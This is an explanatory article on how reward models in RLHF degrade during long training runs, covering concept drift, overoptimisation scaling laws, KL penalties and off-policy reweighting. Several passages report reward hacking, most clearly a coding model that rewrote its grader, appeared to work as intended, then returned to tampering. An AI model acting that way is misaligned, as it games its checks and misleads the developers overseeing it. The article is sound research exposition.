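# Concept drift and adversarial adaptation as threats to reward models in long training runs

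## What is a reward model, and what can drift during training?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores another AI system's outputs in place of a human judge. Developers use it mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard step in turning a raw language model into a chatbot. In reinforcement learning, a system produces outputs, receives a numerical score for each one, and changes so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The rules determine the score in chess, but no rule determines how good a summary is or how tactful an answer is, so developers collect people's judgements and train a model to predict them.

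*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) credits a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues with popularising the standard method. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed the method as a general research programme. Leike and colleagues hoped that one model could learn what people want while another learned how to produce it. People would only have to judge results, which for many tasks is easier than producing them.

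Developers typically fit and check the reward model on outputs from early in the run, then keep using it as the outputs change. Sometimes people also change their minds about what a good output is. Engineers who work with data streams call this kind of problem concept drift, meaning a change over time in the process that generates a model's data.

### The training loop

Take a system that summarises posts from the discussion site Reddit. OpenAI researchers built one for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), and later studies of reward models have often reused the task. The model in training is the *policy*: for any given post, it assigns a probability to every possible summary. It starts as a language model that has already learned to imitate summaries written by people. Training then goes like this:

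1. The policy writes two summaries of the same post, and does so for thousands of posts.
2. Human labellers read each pair and mark the summary they think better.
3. Developers fit the reward model to these comparisons.
4. The policy writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring summaries become more probable. This step repeats many times without further human labels.

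Casper and colleagues note that developers often repeat the process from the first step with the updated policy, which makes it iterated RLHF. The reward model usually stays frozen between rounds.

Fitting the reward model requires some rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(b) − R(a)))

Here R(a) is the score of summary a. Suppose a scores 2.0 and b scores 1.0. Then exp(1.0 − 2.0) is about 0.37, and the predicted probability that a labeller chooses a is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. If the labeller chose a, the penalty is −log 0.73, about 0.31. If the labeller chose b, the penalty is −log 0.27, about 1.31, and fitting moves the two scores closer together or swaps their order.

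The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 12 and 11 also give 0.73, and a score means nothing by itself. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore shifted the scores of every reward model they compared so that the starting policy averaged zero. The formula also assumes that everyone's choices reflect the same score for each summary, which may not hold. The textbook-style *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a detailed answer can suit one user and seem too wordy to another.

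### The KL penalty

Developers rarely let the policy maximise the score alone. The usual objective subtracts a penalty:

average of R − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

The reference is normally the starting policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the reference. Researchers estimate it in nats by sampling summaries from the current policy and averaging the natural logarithm of the ratio of each summary's probability under that policy to its probability under the reference. At 1 nat, a typical sampled summary is about 2.7 times as probable under the current policy as under the reference.

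A cruder way to optimise against a reward model is to draw n outputs from the starting policy and keep the one with the highest score. Gao and colleagues use the formula log n − (n − 1)/n for the KL divergence of this method. For a sense of scale, keeping the best of 1,000 outputs gives a divergence of about 6 nats, and keeping the best of 60,000 gives about 10.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the KL penalty served to keep the policy from collapsing onto a few stock outputs and to keep its summaries near the kind that the reward model had learned from. The penalty doesn't correct wrong scores, though. The best possible policy under this objective is what *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) calls an exponential tilting of the reference. It multiplies each summary's original probability by exp(R/β), where R is the reward model's score and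 β is the weight of the penalty, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the reference policy writes two equally good summaries equally often, and the reward model overrates the first by one point. The optimal policy then writes the overrated summary 2.7 times as often as the other if β is 1, and about 22,000 times as often if β is 0.1.

Gao and colleagues found that the penalty affected true quality in much the same way as stopping training early, although they warn that this result could be sensitive to the training settings. *Controllable AI* (2026) similarly argues that the penalty limits how far the policy moves but doesn't repair a stale or exploitable reward. Researchers still use the penalty, and *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), a paper on training interactive agents, keeps the reference fixed to the base model throughout to preserve variety in what the policy tries.

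### Checked on one set of outputs, used on another

Before the policy updates begin, developers hold back some of the comparisons and count how often the reward model gives the higher score to the summary that the labeller chose. Every summary in that test came from the starting policy, so the result may not hold for the summaries that the policy writes 5,000 updates later. The more useful figure is on-policy accuracy, the reward model's accuracy on outputs of the current policy, but measuring it takes new labels.

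Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the problem to this mismatch. The reward model learned only from the starting model's replies, so its scores become less accurate as the policy moves away from them. Similarly, a bound in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) multiplies the reward model's error on its training data by a factor that reflects how far the policy's outputs have moved from that data. Leike and colleagues argue that a shift in the inputs is more serious for the reward model than for the policy, because developers can sometimes fix a faulty policy by retraining it with a sound reward model, but they can't use a sound policy to fix a faulty reward model.

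Researchers need a standard to show that a reward model's scores have gone wrong, and human labels are too expensive to collect at every stage of every run. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human labeller with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on nine-tenths of those labels and kept the rest for testing. They then trained the policy against a proxy. Because the gold model takes little compute to run and its scores are correct by definition, they could measure the true score at any point in training. A run has reached overoptimisation when the proxy's score keeps rising while the gold model's score stalls or falls.

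This setup makes the measurements more precise but less realistic. Unlike people, the gold model always labeled the same pair the same way. It also shared its architecture with the proxy models, which may have made it easier to imitate than a person. Because the gold model was frozen, its standards could not change. Experiments of this design can therefore measure the effects of a shift in a policy's outputs, but not of a change in what people want.

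### Two kinds of drift, and four speeds

The formal definitions come from work on data streams, in areas such as fraud detection and industrial sensors. Write x for what a model receives and y for the right answer. For a reward model, x is a post with a pair of summaries, and y is the labeller's choice. Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022), in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, define concept drift as a change in the joint distribution of the two between time t and some later time t + w:

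P_t(x, y) ≠ P_{t+w}(x, y)

Since P(x, y) = P(y|x) × P(x), a change in P(x, y) means that at least one of the two factors has changed. If only P(x) changes, the model receives different inputs, but the right answer for each input stays the same. This is called covariate shift. If P(y|x) changes, the same input now has a different right answer, which is called real drift. The two often happen together.

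*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates covariate shift with a car detector trained only on data from sunny days. In snow, its inputs look different, but what counts as a car stays the same. For reinforcement learning, *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot that earns 10 points for touching a certain object. Adding a new kind of object to the room is covariate shift, while penalizing the robot for touching the original object is real drift. The guide adds that an agent's learning mainly produces covariate shift, because it changes what the agent does and therefore what it observes.

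*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) defines drift equivalently as statistical dependence between a process's data and the time of observation. If someone shuffled the summaries from a training run and a reader could still guess better than chance which came early and which came late, then P(x) changed during the run. For real drift, the date of a label must help predict the verdict even when one already knows which pair the labeller was looking at.

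Drift can also arrive in different ways over time:

- Sudden drift is a switch at one moment, for example when new guidelines tell labellers to mark down any summary over forty words.
- In gradual drift, data from the old and new distributions arrive mixed, and the mix changes. Labellers who like short summaries might replace the old staff a few at a time.
- In incremental drift there is no such mixture, because the distribution itself slides. Everyone's preferred length shrinks by a word a month.
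- Recurring drift brings back an earlier state, as when readers want more detail during every election campaign.

Papers use these terms inconsistently. "Distributional shift" means a change in the inputs in Leike and colleagues and a change in P(y|x) in Barboza and colleagues, which is close to the opposite. "Virtual drift" requires P(y|x) to stay fixed according to Bayram and colleagues, while Hinder and colleagues apply it to any change in P(x). "Concept shift" sometimes means a change in P(y|x) and sometimes just sudden drift. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (Lesort, Caccia and Rish, 2021) calls the whole family "context drift" and keeps "concept drift" for one part of it. *Explore More, Drift Less* uses "policy drift" for a gap between the distribution a policy samples from and the one its update assumes. From here on, covariate shift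 means a change in P(x) with P(y|x) fixed, real drift means a change in P(y|x), and concept drift covers both.

### Drift in the summariser

Covariate shift is a change in the reward model's inputs without a change in how a labeller would judge any given pair. For example, if Reddit summaries grow longer over the first few thousand updates, as they did in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a reward model trained on summaries of perhaps thirty words has to score summaries of sixty, even though the posts are the same.

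Meanwhile, readers start browsing on their phones and want two lines at most. If they were shown a pair of summaries from the original data, many would now choose the one that was originally rejected. This is real drift that the policy did not cause, and the reward model would be out of date even if policy training had never begun. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits of the labellers for labels that change over time, but for unusual outputs from the trained policy it recommends collecting new data as training proceeds, along with adversarial prompts.

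The policy can also drift towards phrasings that the reward model scores wrongly. An appendix to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* prints summaries from a policy that researchers had deliberately over-optimised against the reward model, and they are garbled, misspelt and oddly alike. Readers would reject them, yet the reward model scored them highly. Formally this is still covariate shift, since P(y|x) has not changed. But here the reward model's own scores steer the updates, so the outputs move towards its errors, and a reward model with different errors would have led the policy somewhere else. Drift that depends on the deployed scorer in this way is adversarial drift. It requires no intent, although the older research on it concerns people who do intend it, such as spammers.

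Leike and colleagues observe that an agent in a simulated world can exploit only the reward model errors it can reach by acting in that world. A language model can reach more of these errors because it writes every word of the summary that the reward model scores.

Some of the growth in length that looks like ordinary covariate shift was presumably adversarial drift, because the reward model overvalued length. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, people edited summaries to improve them. When an edit made a summary shorter, human judges preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

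### What makes a run long

Drift depends on how many updates are made against one unchanged reward model and how far each update moves the policy. Hours of computing are a poor measure of this, because a very large model may make 300 updates in a week while a small one can make 30,000. Without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that the KL divergence from the starting policy grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. If developers refit the reward model on new comparisons every hundred updates, the training is in this sense a series of short runs, however many weeks it lasts. The length of the task is also separate from the number of updates, since an agent can work for hours on one assignment and receive a single update at the end.

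A flaw in a reward can go unnoticed for much of a long run. *R²PO* (2026) reports a case that used a fixed rule instead of a learned reward model. The rule checked that a response contained the tags marking its reasoning and answer, but it allowed repeated tags, which the final evaluation rejected. The model had mastered the format by step 100. In measurements up to step 3,000, redundant blocks of reasoning appeared only late in training and then became more common at an accelerating rate, although the rule had allowed them since the first update.

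A model may stop trying to tamper with its reward and start again later in training. *Controllable AI* describes a coding experiment in which the model could rewrite the program that graded its work. Leike and colleagues would class rewriting the grader as reward tampering, which a more accurate scorer does not prevent. The model tried to tamper from the start and failed, then solved the tasks instead. An inspection at that stage would have found it working as intended. It returned to tampering once that earned more reward than further improvement on the tasks.

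## Why does a reward model become less accurate as the policy changes?

Training makes high-scoring outputs more common. An output can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so the outputs that training favours are on average worse than their scores suggest. This is true even if the reward model's errors are random and the outputs still resemble its training data.

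### Selection on error

Gao and colleagues work through the simplest case. An output has a gold reward X, the reward model adds an error Z, and training sees only the sum, S = X + Z. If X and Z are independent and normally distributed, the expected gold reward of an output with score s is

E[X | S = s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The formula holds because, when two quantities are jointly normal, the expected value of one given the other is a linear function whose slope is their covariance divided by the variance of the known quantity. Here the known quantity is S, whose variance is Var(X) + Var(Z). Its covariance with X is Var(X), because the error Z is unrelated to X.

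Suppose both averages are zero, the gold reward has variance 1, and an output scores 2. If the error also has variance 1, the slope is 1/2 and the expected gold reward is 1. If the error has variance 4, as it might for outputs far from the training data, the slope is 1/5 and the expected gold reward is 0.4.

In this model, a higher score always means a higher expected gold reward, because the slope is positive whatever the variances are. Some of the optimisation is wasted, though. With error variance 1, pushing the score from 2 to 4 raises the expected gold reward only from 1 to 2. Yet in their experiments, Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward rise and then fall. They concluded that either the errors break the model's assumptions or some other effect is also present.

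The expected gold reward can fall as the score rises if the reward model's error varies more on some kinds of output than on others. Suppose the policy starts with familiar outputs, where the error variance is 1 and the outputs it favours score 2. It then moves to an unfamiliar kind of output, where the error variance is 4 and it can easily reach scores of 3. The expected gold reward falls from 1 to 0.6 while the score rises from 2 to 3.

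The errors can also be biased in one direction. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained only on cases where the longer answer is better. It learns to reward length even past the point where extra length improves an answer. They had seen this in other experiments, where trained policies wrote very long answers to questions that needed short ones. They expect this type of failure outside the range of the training data to account for most of the decline in their results.

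### The best fit for one policy is not the best fit for the next

Ackermann and colleagues base their argument on how developers fit the reward model. The argument doesn't depend on selection, so it would hold even if the policy changed for reasons unrelated to the score.

Suppose labellers like summaries of about 40 words and mark down anything shorter or longer, and the reward model can only fit a straight line relating length to score. The starting policy writes summaries of 20 to 35 words. Within that range the longer summary tends to win, so the best line slopes upwards. Another million comparisons from the same policy would make the estimate of the slope more precise, but the line would still slope upwards. Later the policy writes summaries of 50 to 70 words, and the best line for those slopes downwards, even though the labellers' taste hasn't changed.

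The general argument goes like this:

1. Fitting minimises the average prediction penalty on pairs from the starting policy. With more and more comparisons, the result approaches the best available reward model for those pairs. Call it A.
2. Later updates use scores for the current policy's outputs. The reward model they need is the one with the lowest average penalty on pairs from the current policy. Call it B.
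3. On the current policy's pairs, A's penalty can't be lower than B's, because B has the lowest penalty by definition. A is guaranteed to match B only while the current policy is still the starting policy, which usually means the first update.
4. Since training uses A's scores where it needs B's, the updates generally point in a somewhat wrong direction. The policy that maximises A's score will generally earn less, by B's standard, than the policy that maximises B's.

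Ackermann and colleagues conclude that standard RLHF is statistically inconsistent, meaning that it may not produce the best policy even with unlimited comparisons and unlimited training.

The argument holds only if no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces human judgement exactly. If one did, it would be the best fit for every policy, and training on enough data would find it. The assumption is surely true of real reward models, but the argument doesn't show how far apart A and B are, and the gap might be small for a large, flexible reward model. Such a model would still be short of data, because a starting policy that hardly ever writes 60-word summaries provides very few comparisons of them.

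Leike and colleagues wanted a reward model that is accurate on outputs the policy has never produced, so that training can encourage the policy to explore the good ones and avoid the bad ones. They knew of no principled way to achieve this.

### A frozen reward model in Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) gave an early demonstration in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained agents to play nine Atari games without access to the game score. In most runs, a program with access to the score stood in for the human and compared pairs of clips of the agent's play, each less than two seconds long. The reward model normally kept learning during the run from comparisons of the agent's latest play, up to 6,800 in total.

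For the test, the researchers took the reward model from the best run of each game, froze it, and trained a new agent against it from scratch. Although the new agent had a fully trained reward model from the first step, it didn't do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model had learned alongside them. It did much worse in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. The agent found behaviour that the reward model overrated, and the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed.

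Each frozen reward model was taken from the end of a successful run, so it had been accurate enough for the agent it trained with. The new agent explored differently and reached behaviour that no one had corrected. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when the reward model was frozen. When it kept receiving new comparisons, the game score sometimes fell temporarily as the predicted reward rose, especially if the labels were noisy.

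The collapse occurred in three of the nine games, and the published curves show a single run for each. Those three were the games the researchers had added to the usual set because they are hard to explore. A reward model plausibly has more gaps in a game where the training clips never show most of the possible behaviour, although the experiment didn't test this.

### Reweighting old comparisons

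Fresh comparisons of the current policy's outputs would fill such gaps, but they cost time and money. Ackermann and colleagues tried to get more out of the comparisons that developers already have. Their method, Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM), pauses policy training from time to time and refits the reward model, giving more weight to old pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. The technique is known as importance weighting. For a pair of responses a and b to the same prompt, the weight is

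w = [π_i(a) × π_i(b)] / [π_1(a) × π_1(b)]

where π_1 is the probability under the starting policy and π_i the probability under the current one. If the current policy is twice as likely to write each response, the pair counts four times. The labeller's verdict doesn't appear in the formula, because its probability for a given pair is the same whichever policy wrote the pair, and so it cancels. The method therefore corrects for covariate shift only. If people's preferences had changed in the meantime, reweighting would faithfully reproduce the old ones.

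With these weights, the average penalty on the old pairs has the same expected value as the average penalty on new pairs would have. Given unlimited data, the refitted reward model performs as well as B on the current policy's pairs. For N comparisons, Ackermann and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ its penalty exceeds B's by no more than

4 × W × ℜ_N + W × C × √((2/N) × ln(2/δ))

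C is the largest possible penalty for a single comparison, and W is the largest weight. ℜ_N is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well reward models of this kind could fit random noise in N samples. Both ℜ_N and the second term shrink towards zero as N grows. For the ordinary reward model, the corresponding limit contains terms that compare the two policies and don't shrink as N grows.

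The difficulty is that W can be very large. If a response has 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) and each is about 5% more probable under the current policy, a mean log-ratio of 0.05, the log-ratios add up to 10 and the response gets a weight of e^10, or about 22,000. If the other response in the pair has the same ratio, the pair's weight is e^20, or about 485 million. A handful of comparisons would then determine the whole fit. Doubling W doubles the error bound, and bringing it back down takes about four times as many comparisons.

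Ackermann and colleagues dealt with this in their language-model experiments by flattening the weights, which means raising each one to a small power. They used 0.001, which turns 22,000 into 1.01. They also capped every weight at 10 before flattening, so no pair ended up with a weight above about 1.002. Weights below one could end up slightly further from one, since a ratio of e^−50 becomes about 0.95. They describe the exponent as roughly taking the geometric mean of the per-token ratios, but for their 106-token chatbot responses that would need an exponent closer to 0.01. With 0.001, refitting the reward model gave all the old comparisons nearly equal weight.

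The results were still good. The table gives the share of prompts on which the gold standard, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, preferred the trained policy's response to a reference response. The policies were small open models from the Pythia and Qwen families.

| Task and policy | Ordinary RLHF | One correction | Two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
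| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row is an average of three runs, and each of the others is from a single run. The chatbot gains are small enough that a second run might change them. When GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial model, replaced the gold reward model as both labeller and judge, one correction raised the summariser's win rate from 57.0% to 62.9%, and two raised it to 70.4%. The extra fitting increased training time from 549 to 653 minutes.

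It is less clear that the reweighting caused the improvement. Each correction also moved the reference point of the KL penalty from the starting policy to the current one. In a separate single-run comparison on summaries, ordinary RLHF won 59.6% of the time. Moving the reference while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method with one correction reached 68.6%. Nearly nine-tenths of the first round's gain therefore came without any change to the reward model, which isn't surprising because the weights varied so little.

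The best evidence for the principle is a toy problem in the same paper, where the researchers did not flatten the importance weights. The policy chose points on a plane, and the reward model was a network with four hidden units. The reward model was accurate around the starting policy but quickly became less accurate as the policy moved. The true reward improved at first and then got worse. Refitting the reward model with the full weights after every 200,000 samples brought the policy close to the optimum in three rounds, without any new labels.

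### The overoptimisation curve

These arguments don't establish how much a policy can be optimised against a given reward model before that reward model becomes unreliable. Gao and colleagues measured this, and most later work starts from their results. Their policies, trained in the gold-model setup described above, were GPT-3 models with 1.2 or 6 billion parameters, so the exact numbers reflect the models of 2022.

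They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, whose gold reward counts as zero. Keeping the best of n outputs gave

R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

and reinforcement learning gave

R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

In both laws, α describes the early gain and β describes how strongly further optimisation reduces it. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then found that it held up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning law can't be right very close to zero, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted worse.

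The peak of the reinforcement learning law is where its slope is zero:

α − β × log d − β = 0, so d* = exp(α/β − 1)

With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold reward peaks at d* = e, or about 2.7, which is a KL divergence of about 7.4 nats. The gold reward at the peak is β × d*, about 1.36. It falls back to zero at d = e², a divergence of about 55 nats, and beyond that the policy is worse than the one training started from. If β is 0.4 instead, the peak moves to d = 4.5, or about 20 nats, and the gold reward there is 1.79. Because β appears in an exponent, a modest improvement in the reward model allows nearly three times as much divergence before the gold reward starts to fall.

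Larger reward models had a lower β for reinforcement learning, while α could stay the same for all sizes. Gao and colleagues interpreted the lower β as greater robustness to unfamiliar outputs. More comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training because it performed better at the start, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's. The researchers had expected the larger policy to overoptimise sooner. Their policies could not deliberately manipulate a reward model, and they warn against extrapolating the results to policies that can.

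KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing optimization methods. Reinforcement learning required a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

The same curve appears in direct alignment methods, which have no separate reward model and train the policy directly on a fixed set of human comparisons, without sampling new outputs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained summarisers of three sizes with three such methods and used GPT-4 to judge the results. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, and many runs with a loose KL constraint peaked after a quarter of the data. Gao and colleagues' law for reinforcement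 learning fitted these results well, although a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well.

In standard RLHF, the usual explanation for this curve is that the reward model has to score outputs unlike any in its training data. Direct alignment produces the same shape without generating outputs during training, so there must be another possible cause. The curve is therefore weaker evidence about causes than it may appear. For direct alignment, Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a fixed set of comparisons leaves too much of the policy's behaviour undetermined.

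Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

The log M part of the rule comes from the limited number of responses in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the data provides no information about any others. The policy therefore can't do better, on average, than to pick the best of the responses in the data, and the expected maximum of 2M normally distributed rewards grows only with the square root of log 2M. In a test with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

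The sensible KL divergence grows very slowly with the amount of data. The full bound replaces log M with log(1 + 2pM), where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is one in a thousand, 100,000 comparisons support about 5.3 nats and a million support about 7.6, so ten times the labelling adds only 2.3 nats. The theory assumes that developers choose the pairs without knowing how good the responses are, so the bound doesn't apply to methods that keep collecting comparisons on the outputs of an improving policy. The theory also gives only an upper limit on the gain, which doesn't by itself explain why the gold reward should fall.

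### Evidence on the KL penalty

A KL penalty can hold a policy near the distance from its starting point where quality peaks. However, when Gao and colleagues trained policies with several penalty weights, the penalised policies had no higher gold reward at any given KL divergence than an unpenalised policy that reached the same divergence during training. The penalty only made the policy settle earlier, hence the comparison with early stopping above. The penalised policies had higher proxy scores at the same divergence, so the gap between proxy and gold was wider, and the researchers left the penalty out of all their other experiments.

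Their warning about training settings deserves some attention, since they had mostly used default values. Their reinforcement learning algorithm restrains how far each update moves the policy from a recent version. For reasons they couldn't explain, this seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

Later work supports the finding for a penalty with a fixed reference. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that policies trained against a 14-billion-parameter judge exploited it in a similar way at penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. A much larger judge provided the gold standard. Ackermann and colleagues improved their ordinary RLHF runs by tuning the penalty weight, but no setting matched the version with a moving reference.

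*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why moving the reference might help. Suppose that small changes to an output make only small changes to its true quality. If the reward model gives two nearly identical outputs very different scores, it must then be wrong about at least one of them. A policy on a narrow peak of the reward model's score will produce more of these pairs than a policy on a broad peak. The paper reports that moving the reference led training towards broader peaks, where the reward model was more accurate.

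They then aimed for broad peaks directly, by penalising the size of the training gradient. This penalty worked better than a KL penalty on summaries and on mathematics, whether the rewards came from rules or from a language model judge. In one run with a judge, the gradient grew sharply just as the policy began to exploit the judge.

The proof covers continuous actions, while text is made of separate tokens. It also doesn't cover broad regions where the reward model is wrong throughout. Overvaluing length may be such an error, since the score would rise smoothly with every extra word. Ackermann and colleagues (2026) note that some developers, including the teams behind the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models, have dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards. They warn that dropping it with a learned reward model or a judge risks exploitation.

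Whether a KL penalty can work depends partly on how large the reward model's worst errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) gives two results for a score that is the sum of true quality and an error. If the error is independent of quality and has light tails, as a normal distribution does, the best policy under a KL penalty has higher true quality than the starting policy. If the error has heavy tails, so that enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly rare, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high penalised score while its true quality stays about the same as the starting policy's.

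If a reward model makes rare but very large errors, a policy can exploit them while staying close to the original policy. Suppose the reward model overrates one in a trillion of the original policy's outputs by a million points. A new policy that writes such outputs 0.1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, has a KL divergence from the original of only about 0.02 nats, yet its average score is 1,000 points higher. No ordinary KL penalty would offset that gain. If the errors were instead normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a one-in-a-trillion error would be about 7 points, and the same shift would raise the average score by only 0.007.

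A penalty can also do harm when training is going well. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies policies trained with an automatic checker that accepts correct answers but also some hacks. In one setting, training without a penalty made hacks rarer among the accepted answers. Raising the penalty weight to 0.3 cancelled that improvement and cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. The penalty pulled the policy back towards the starting model's mixture of correct answers and hacks. That pull helps only if the starting mixture is better than the one training would otherwise reach.

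## Does a good validation score before training predict accuracy during it?

In several experiments, training against the reward model with the better validation score gave worse results. Other evidence suggests that a good validation score can predict accuracy during training, including a case where a frozen judge stayed well calibrated over 100 updates.

### Accuracy on which outputs?

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define accuracy for a given prompt and a given distribution D over pairs of outputs. It is the probability that a pair (a, b) drawn from D satisfies

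sign(R(a) − R(b)) = sign(G(a) − G(b))

where R is the reward model's score and G is the gold reward. In other words, accuracy is the share of pairs that both put in the same order. Because D is part of the definition, the same reward model can have very different accuracies on different sets of pairs.

Suppose a reward model for summaries picks the better one 95% of the time when the other is plainly bad, but only 55% of the time when both are good. If 80% of the validation pairs contain a plainly bad summary, its validation accuracy is 87%. If the policy later improves until only 10% of its pairs contain one, accuracy falls to 59%, even though neither the reward model nor people's preferences have changed.

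Razin and colleagues measured such a gap with five reward models for one policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The reward models differed in how many of their training prompts used pairs of the policy's own outputs. The other prompts used responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of other models' outputs. A stronger reward model supplied the gold labels.

| Training prompts with the policy's own outputs | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback | Reward variance |
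|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |

The reward model that did best on UltraFeedback did worst on the policy's outputs, so a developer who relied on the public data would have picked the wrong one. All these measurements predate the first update, so the 17.5-point gap in the last row includes no drift, and training could widen it.

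### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but training also depends on how far apart they are. An update makes an output more likely roughly in proportion to how far its score exceeds the average for that prompt. If the reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write, the policy hardly changes. Razin and colleagues measure the spread of scores with reward variance, the average squared difference between the score of an output sampled from the policy and the mean score.

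For example, three equally likely summaries might have gold rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. One reward model scores them 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, and uses the rest of its range on outputs that the policy almost never writes. Its accuracy on the three is perfect, but the variance of its scores is only about 0.00007. A second reward model scores the three summaries 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, which reverses the order of the two weaker ones. It gets one pair in three wrong, but its variance is 0.06, about 900 times as high.

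Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the variance. Other things equal, the first reward model's minimum time is nearly ten times as long. They also prove that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that trains it arbitrarily slowly and an almost entirely inaccurate one that trains it fast. The inaccurate one can rank nearly all outputs wrongly, as long as it scores one very good output far above the rest.

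The second proof assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible output, but experiments with ordinary language models agreed with it. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs, and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The negative correlations may not hold in general, because the researchers tested only a handful of reward models and deliberately built one of them to be perfectly accurate with low variance. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

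Accuracy matters more as training goes on. The less accurate reward models produced faster gains at first, but their gold reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. One public reward model had the highest variance for every policy tested. Training with it raised its own score the most, but it was too inaccurate for gold reward to rise as much. Variance also depends on the policy, and Razin and colleagues show that the best reward model for one starting policy can be a poor one for another. Because training changes the policy, a reward model that suits the starting policy may be a poor one halfway through.

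### Low error and high regret

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri and colleagues (2024) compare a reward model's average error on its data distribution with the regret of the policy trained against it. Regret is how much less gold reward the trained policy earns than the best available policy. They prove that a sufficiently small error guarantees low regret. But they also prove that for any fixed error, however small, some realistic data distributions allow a reward model with that error to produce a policy with high regret.

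The two results are compatible because what counts as sufficiently small depends on the data. A simplified version of the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose every possible output has a probability of at least p in the data, and the reward model's average error is E.
2. The errors on any two outputs can't then add up to more than E/p, because those two alone would push the average above E.
3. A policy that always picks the highest score goes wrong only if the reward model overrates the output it picks, underrates the best one, or both. The gold reward it loses is at most the sum of those two errors, and so at most E/p.

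This guarantee is useless for language. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^940 possible 200-token responses, so p can be no larger than 10^−940.

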